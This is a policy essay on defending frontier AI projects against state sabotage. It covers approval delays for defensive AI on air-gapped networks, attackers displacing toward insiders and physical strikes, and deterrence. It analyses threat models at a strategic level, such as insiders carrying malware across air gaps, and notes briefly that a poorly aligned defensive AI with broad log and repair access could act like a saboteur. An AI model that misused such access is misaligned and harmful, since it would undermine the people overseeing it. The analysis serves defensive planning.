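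Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13, and 17 former national security officials backed the request a week later. The government opposed it on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, based on three earlier cases. As of November 20, Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the company was "definitely" still a risk. He objects that Anthropic's terms forbid uses such as weapons development, which is the purpose of much of the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

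A project that fears sabotage can lose its defensive AI for reasons unrelated to security flaws. If it had built its monitoring around one supplier's model, it would have to replace that model and get the new one approved, and its defenses would be weaker in the meantime. Keeping a second supplier's model approved and ready would avoid most of that gap. Michael gave avoiding dependence on one partner as the reason for signing agreements with several companies.

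The case also bears on how far operators of an isolated network can trust a supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after installation. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its ability, in theory, to send updates. An air gap can stop a supplier from changing an installed model, but it doesn't reveal how the supplier trained it. A Chinese project that used a private company's model would have the same problem.

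### What is known about China

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, forbids connecting classified computers to the internet and requires an inspection before a classified system goes into use. A Chinese project on such a network would therefore need some form of authorization for AI defenses and some way to transfer them onto the network. China publishes no audits comparable to GAO's, so outsiders cannot tell whether its approvals take weeks or years.

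Several of China's best models are open-weight, so Chinese military units can run them without the developer's staff or consent. In 2025, Reuters reported on procurement notices in which the Chinese military sought systems built on DeepSeek's models. But American export controls limit China's supply of the best chips, which makes it harder to set some aside for air-gapped networks.

### Smaller models, physical limits and faster approval

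A project could install a smaller or open-weight model that its own staff can run. If an open-weight model four to seven months behind the frontier took one month to approve and a frontier model took six, the two would give roughly the same protection when they went into use. A modest model may be good enough for investigating alerts, a task that seems to gain little from extra computation, but finding flaws that a rival's best model would miss requires a stronger one.

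The project can do much of that search outside the air gap, because most of the software on an isolated network is public or commercial. It can examine an identical copy with the newest model and carry only the repairs across. This avoids the slowest step, authorizing the model, though someone still has to approve the repairs. The project's secret training code has to stay inside, so it can be searched only with whatever model is available there.

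Physical limits do not depend on software. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* describes methods from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, for identifying the functions that must not fail and putting the worst failures beyond the reach of any digital attack. In a computing cluster, these limits might include a mechanical cutoff that protects the cooling equipment whatever the software commands, and copies of a model saved on media that nobody can overwrite. A new attacking model doesn't make such limits obsolete. They shorten the delay after an attack, but they can't detect that a training run has gone subtly wrong.

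Approval can also become faster, at least for simpler systems. A US government software team cut its usual approval time from six months to less than one month, according to an account republished by Code Climate (2018). Carroll recommends that an approval from one military authority count across the department, except for listed systems such as nuclear command. She also recommends that AI continuously attack approved systems to find their flaws. She does not recommend skipping the initial assessment, because no later penalty can undo the loss of sensitive data.

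In his memo, Hegseth accepts more risk than that. He considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. Imperfect alignment may be tolerable in a planning tool. But a defensive AI that can read every log and is allowed to install repairs could do as much damage as a saboteur, so the project should test it more carefully than its other AI tools.

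The government may already have a way to approve new models for classified systems a month sooner. A June 2026 executive order called for a 30-day review of new frontier models before their release, and CSIS supports this review. If the officials who authorize classified systems tested each model during the same 30 days, they would finish much of their work by release day.

### Would the best defenses arrive in time?

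Whether an AI lead protects an isolated network depends on whether approving the defensive AI takes longer than the rival needs to catch up. The table compares the AI defending an isolated network with the best AI the rival could use against it.

| Time to get a new model working inside | Rival 7 months behind | Rival 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, the Pentagon's target | Defender 6 months ahead | Defender 3 months ahead |
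| 6 months, the low end of estimates | Defender 1 month ahead | Defender 2 months behind |
| 3 years, the high end | Defender 29 months behind | Defender 32 months behind |

If approvals take as long as practitioners report, a leading state could have the best AI and still defend its most sensitive network with a model no better than its rival's. The table is somewhat pessimistic, because replacing a model inside an approved system should take less time than a first approval. But it is too optimistic if the rival steals the newest model.

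A project that trains its models behind the air gap is in a much better position because its newest model is already there. It still needs permission to use the model for defense, access to the logs and a share of the chips, but a single project director could arrange all three. A project that starts in ordinary commercial data centers, as the American ones have, and later moves behind an air gap is in more danger. It would need new authorizations and clearances while its old defenses wound down, and the move could provoke an early attack, as any hardening announced in advance could. A government could shorten the transition by clearing staff and approving the procedure for replacing models before the move begins.

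## Historical cases: do hardened targets push saboteurs toward insiders and physical attack?

A rival that can no longer reach a project through its networks may instead recruit one of the project's employees or bomb its buildings. Security researchers use the term displacement for an attacker's switch to another method or target after a defender hardens the first. The protection that a leading project gains from better cyber defense therefore depends partly on how its rival responds.

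### How displacement works

Suppose a rival can delay the leader's project by a month in three ways. A software attack takes 1 unit of combined effort and risk, an attack through an insider takes 3, and a physical attack takes 10, which includes the risk that the leader will respond with force. The rival chooses the software attack. If hardening raises the software attack to 5 units, the rival recruits an insider instead. Hardening has not prevented the attack, but it has tripled the rival's combined effort and risk.

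The rival always takes the easiest route, so the leader gains nothing by raising the difficulty of a software attack above 3 until it also deals with insiders.

| What the leader hardens | Software | Insider | Physical | Rival's cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 10 | Software, at 1 |
| Software | 5 | 3 | 10 | Insider, at 3 |
| Software, and access by staff | 5 | 8 | 10 | Software, at 5 |
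| Both, much further | 12 | 12 | 10 | Physical attack, at 10 |

The same defenses can deter one rival government and lead another to change its method of attack. A rival that values a month of delay at 2 units gives up as soon as the leader hardens its software. A rival that values it at 4 units switches to an insider, then gives up once the leader also limits staff access. At 15 units, the rival attacks in every row and uses a physical attack in the last.

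In practice, the difficulty of a cyberattack and the difficulty of using an insider are less separate than this. An insider can carry malicious software across an air gap, so hardening the target's software also makes the insider less useful. A state with a large intelligence service can try both routes at once.

### What airport metal detectors did to terrorism

The best measurements of displacement come from research on terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) counted several kinds of international terrorist attack in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. They predicted each count from the recent counts of all the kinds, which allowed a change in one kind to affect the others. They then estimated how much each count changed after a new policy began, such as the metal detectors that airports installed in early 1973.

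After airports installed the detectors, hijackings fell by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about 4 at first and just over 5 later, according to Gaibulloev and Sandler's *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (2019). On those figures, other hostage-taking replaced a third to two-fifths of the lost hijackings. Assassinations also rose. A later analysis found that attacks with casualties rose by about 9 a quarter at first and 12 in the long run, because terrorists replaced hijackings, which usually killed few people before 2001, with deadlier attacks.

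An earlier study by the economist William Landes judged the detectors a clear success, but it counted only American hijackings, the type of attack the detectors were meant to stop. A security team that counts only break-ins would likewise miss attackers who switched to other methods.

Estimates of the amount of displacement vary. Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article, describes Enders's result as a one-for-one replacement of hijackings by other attacks, much more than the survey's hostage-taking figures imply. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, reports that a review pooling five studies found about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they provide little independent confirmation. According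 to Public Safety Canada, the Canadian government's security department, the same review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure.

Displacement is also not inevitable. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They found some displacement, but also cases where protecting one target reduced attacks on others. The attacker's motive seems to matter. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that the security measures of the period reduced hijackings by people without a terrorist purpose but not hijackings by terrorists.

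### How far this applies to states

A terrorist group that wants publicity can attack an office building instead of an airliner, but a state that wants to delay one AI project has fewer substitutes. The victim can also retaliate against the state's territory and economy, which makes the harder routes less attractive to a state than to a terrorist group. But a state has far more money, and a government that fears conquest resembles the committed hijackers more than the opportunists. The direction of the finding probably carries over to states, but the fraction doesn't.

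The embassy results are a closer parallel. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying embassies reduced armed takeovers in the long run but increased assassinations. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, the attackers killed diplomats outside the walls. Even if an AI project's cluster is well guarded, its researchers could similarly be attacked when they leave work.

Hardening targets in one country can also push attacks into others. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that tighter border security after 2001 shifted terrorist attacks from North America and Europe to the Middle East, Africa and Asia. If a leading state hardens its sites at home, its clusters in allied countries may become the easier targets.

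### The campaign against Iran's nuclear program

Iran's nuclear program is the longest known case of states sabotaging a rival's strategic technology. Most experts attribute the cyberattack to the United States and Israel, and the killings and explosions to Israel, which rarely acknowledged them at the time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | The Stuxnet worm damages about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz |
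| 2010–2012 | Assassins kill four scientists and wound another |
| July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz |
| November 2020 | Gunfire kills Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear scientist |
| April 2021 | An explosion cuts power to the underground halls at Natanz |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombs the main nuclear sites |

The dates in the table don't fit displacement very well as an explanation, in which Iran's enemies moved on to targeting people and then to bombing because Iran had cleaned up its computers after Stuxnet. The first scientist was killed in January 2010, about five months before anyone publicly identified Stuxnet, so the killings began while the cyberattack was still working. The known killings later stopped for almost nine years. Iran negotiated for part of that time and accepted limits on its program in 2015, and the violence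 resumed after the United States left the agreement in 2018. Politics explains this pause better than computer security does.

By 2025, Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which made delay more valuable to Israel. Israeli strikes in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defenses and weakened its allies, which made bombing less risky. Either change could have led Israel to bomb Iran even if cyber sabotage had become no harder.

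Failed cyberattacks may also be missing from the record, since neither side has much reason to announce them. If Iran blocked several attempts after 2010, displacement would explain more of the sequence than the public evidence suggests.

Physical hardening had a clearer effect. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, out of reach of Israel's bombs. This helped draw the United States, a stronger attacker, into the war, and it struck the plant with its heaviest conventional bombs. American estimates of the resulting delay to the program ranged from a few months to about two years, so the most escalatory route did not permanently halt it either.

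The Stuxnet attack on Natanz also combined malware with physical access. The site had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the malware across the air gap, and journalists have reported that a person recruited by Dutch intelligence helped. An AI project that moves its training behind an air gap should expect its rival to want an insider more than before, even if the sabotage is still done with software.

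### Insiders at AI and chip companies

In the most relevant case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said that its commercial models were unaffected and that rumors of much larger losses were exaggerated. No public evidence connects the case to a foreign state. The case shows that a junior person with ordinary access can disrupt training. ByteDance did not prevent the interference, although it had every record of what the intern's account did.

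The other documented cases are thefts. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. He had copied more than 1,000 files over about a year before Google found out. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about the most advanced chips made by TSMC, the manufacturer that most frontier AI depends on. TSMC said its routine monitoring had detected the activity.

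Such monitoring looks for unusual copying, which a saboteur does not need to do. These few cases can't show how often insiders attempt sabotage, because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary fault and never reach a court.

### Attacks on data centers in 2025 and 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size. The attack followed American and Israeli air strikes across Iran on February 28, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because it hosted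 US military work. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

AWS groups its data centers into zones with separate power and networks so that a region can survive the loss of one. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but do not stop missiles. Repair has been very slow. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on September 15 AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirates zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

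Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centers too. A Russian strike destroyed a Kyiv site of the hosting company MiroHost on September 23. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, which housed three supercomputers, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes a strike that knocked parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga offline.

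These are the closest examples of physical attacks on AI computing, though the motive is uncertain. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) treats AI as the target, while Mint reports that Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its facilities. Export controls will make the Yandex chips hard to replace, so Russia may lose more time than the damage to the buildings suggests.

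None of the 2026 strikes looks like displacement, because the attackers were already at war and there is no sign that they had tried and failed to disable these sites through software. But the strikes show how easily an enemy can hit a data center once a war is under way. Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine from hitting sites on Russian territory, and the American sites that Iran hit were in countries easier to attack than the United States.

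### Why the routes differ for deterrence

A leader can deter an attack only if it can identify the attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. The entries below are rough judgments.

| | Software | Insider | Overt physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deniability | Often good for months | Good until someone catches the insider, who may name the recruiter | Very little |
| People needed | A skilled team, far from the target | One person with access, and a handler | Military forces |
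| Repair time | Days to weeks, longer if nobody notices the damage | Similar, but the insider can choose damage that stays hidden | Months to years |
| Likely response | Sanctions, indictments, counterattacks on networks | Arrests and expulsions | Military force |

A successful overt strike causes the most delay, but the leader knows within hours whom to blame. Deniable sabotage, which includes hiring criminals to damage cables or grid connections, is a less visible option between insiders and missiles. Delaney ranks hostile acts by severity and places deniable sabotage second, just above cyberattacks. If such an act cost the rival 6 units instead of 10, the rival would turn to the project's power supply before resorting to open war, and hardening software alone would not raise the cost of sabotage much.

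Delaney also notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. He expects the norm against such strikes to weaken if fighting has already begun, for example over Taiwan. The Gulf and Russian cases support him. Once two states are at war, the rival has already accepted most of the risk of escalation, so the illustration's figure for a physical attack might fall from 10 to 2 or 3, below the figure for a well-hardened software route.

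Retaliation has a mixed record as a deterrent. Gaibulloev and Sandler write that after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorists brought planned attacks forward. Attacks on American and British interests jumped, then dropped, and the average did not change. States have more to lose than terrorist groups, but a leading state that punishes a minor act of sabotage could provoke its rival to use other prepared attacks early.

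### What AI can do about insiders and physical attack

AI should help a good deal against insiders. It can review every change to important code, compare what employees do with what their tasks require, and grant access for an hour instead of a year. It can also reduce the number of people who need access. If each person with access to a training run has a 0.1% chance per year of working for a rival, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does is about 63%. With 100 people it is about 10%. If every important change also needs a second person's approval, the rival needs two of the 100, and the chance of that is about 0.5%.

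These figures assume that the rival recruits at random. An intelligence service would instead look for people who are in debt, are angry or have family within its reach, and a smaller group is easier to study. The project also has to replace the 900 people it removed. If it uses AI agents, it exchanges the risk of bribery for the risk that someone misleads the agents. Close monitoring can also drive away good researchers, which would delay the project even if no rival attacked it.

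A better model helps against physical attack mostly with warning and recovery. Software can combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to spot approaching drones, but the project still needs a way to stop them. Stokel-Walker reports that aviation law usually forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, and that some new drones send no control signals to jam. A state project could get permission, but it would still need the weapons. Operators can also put screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and none of these measures requires a lead in AI.

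Spare capacity helps more. MiroHost's customers mostly kept working because their data and some computers were elsewhere. A frontier project could cheaply store copies of its models and code at distant sites, but a second cluster large enough to continue a record training run would cost about as much as the first. AI could help the project split a run over several smaller sites, making each a less valuable target. But splitting the run also adds connections between sites that an intruder could use, so this protection against missiles can make the project somewhat easier to attack through software.

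### Does hardening make a dangerous attack more likely?

Hardening may push a desperate rival to more dangerous acts, which is why Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity as an option for those who favor MAIM. Alternatively, it may remove the deniable, inexpensive acts and leave only those the rival is too afraid to attempt.

Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how likely the rival is to strike and how bad the result would be. Suppose that without hardening, a rival is certain to sabotage the project through software, which delays the leader by 3 months. After thorough hardening, there is a 90% chance that the rival gives up and a 10% chance that it strikes physically, which delays the leader by 12 months. Hardening then cuts the expected delay from 3 months to 1.2 months, so it looks like a good choice.

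If a strike also has a one-in-ten chance of starting a major war, and the leader considers such a war as bad as losing 1,000 months, a strike is on average as bad as losing 112 months (12 + 0.1 × 1,000). The expected loss after hardening then rises to 11.2 months, and hardening is better only if the chance of a strike is below about 2.7%. Both the 1,000 months and the one-in-ten chance are guesses, and a government could reasonably use a figure ten times as high for either.

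The historical cases give some reason to think the chance of a strike is low between nuclear-armed states at peace. The states that bombed Iran attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and the drone attacks on data centers took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. No nuclear-armed state has bombed another's AI project. But no state has yet believed that a rival's project was about to end its own independence, and that belief would make delaying that project far more valuable than in any of these cases. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently see such a moment coming, which is reassuring for now but is weak evidence about the weeks before near-AGI.

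Leaving software weak on purpose seems a poor way to reduce the risk of physical attack, because it would expose the project to every state and criminal group that values a month of delay at more than 1 unit. In the illustration, raising the software price to 5 and the insider price to 8 deters most of them, and a rival that values delay at 15 would still choose software over missiles. Raising both prices above 10 deters only a few more rivals and makes physical attack the cheapest route for the rest. But no government can set prices this precisely, and a project under real threat will want all the protection it can get. A leader that hardens to that point should therefore build spare capacity first and keep its main clusters out of countries that a rival can strike with less fear of retaliation.
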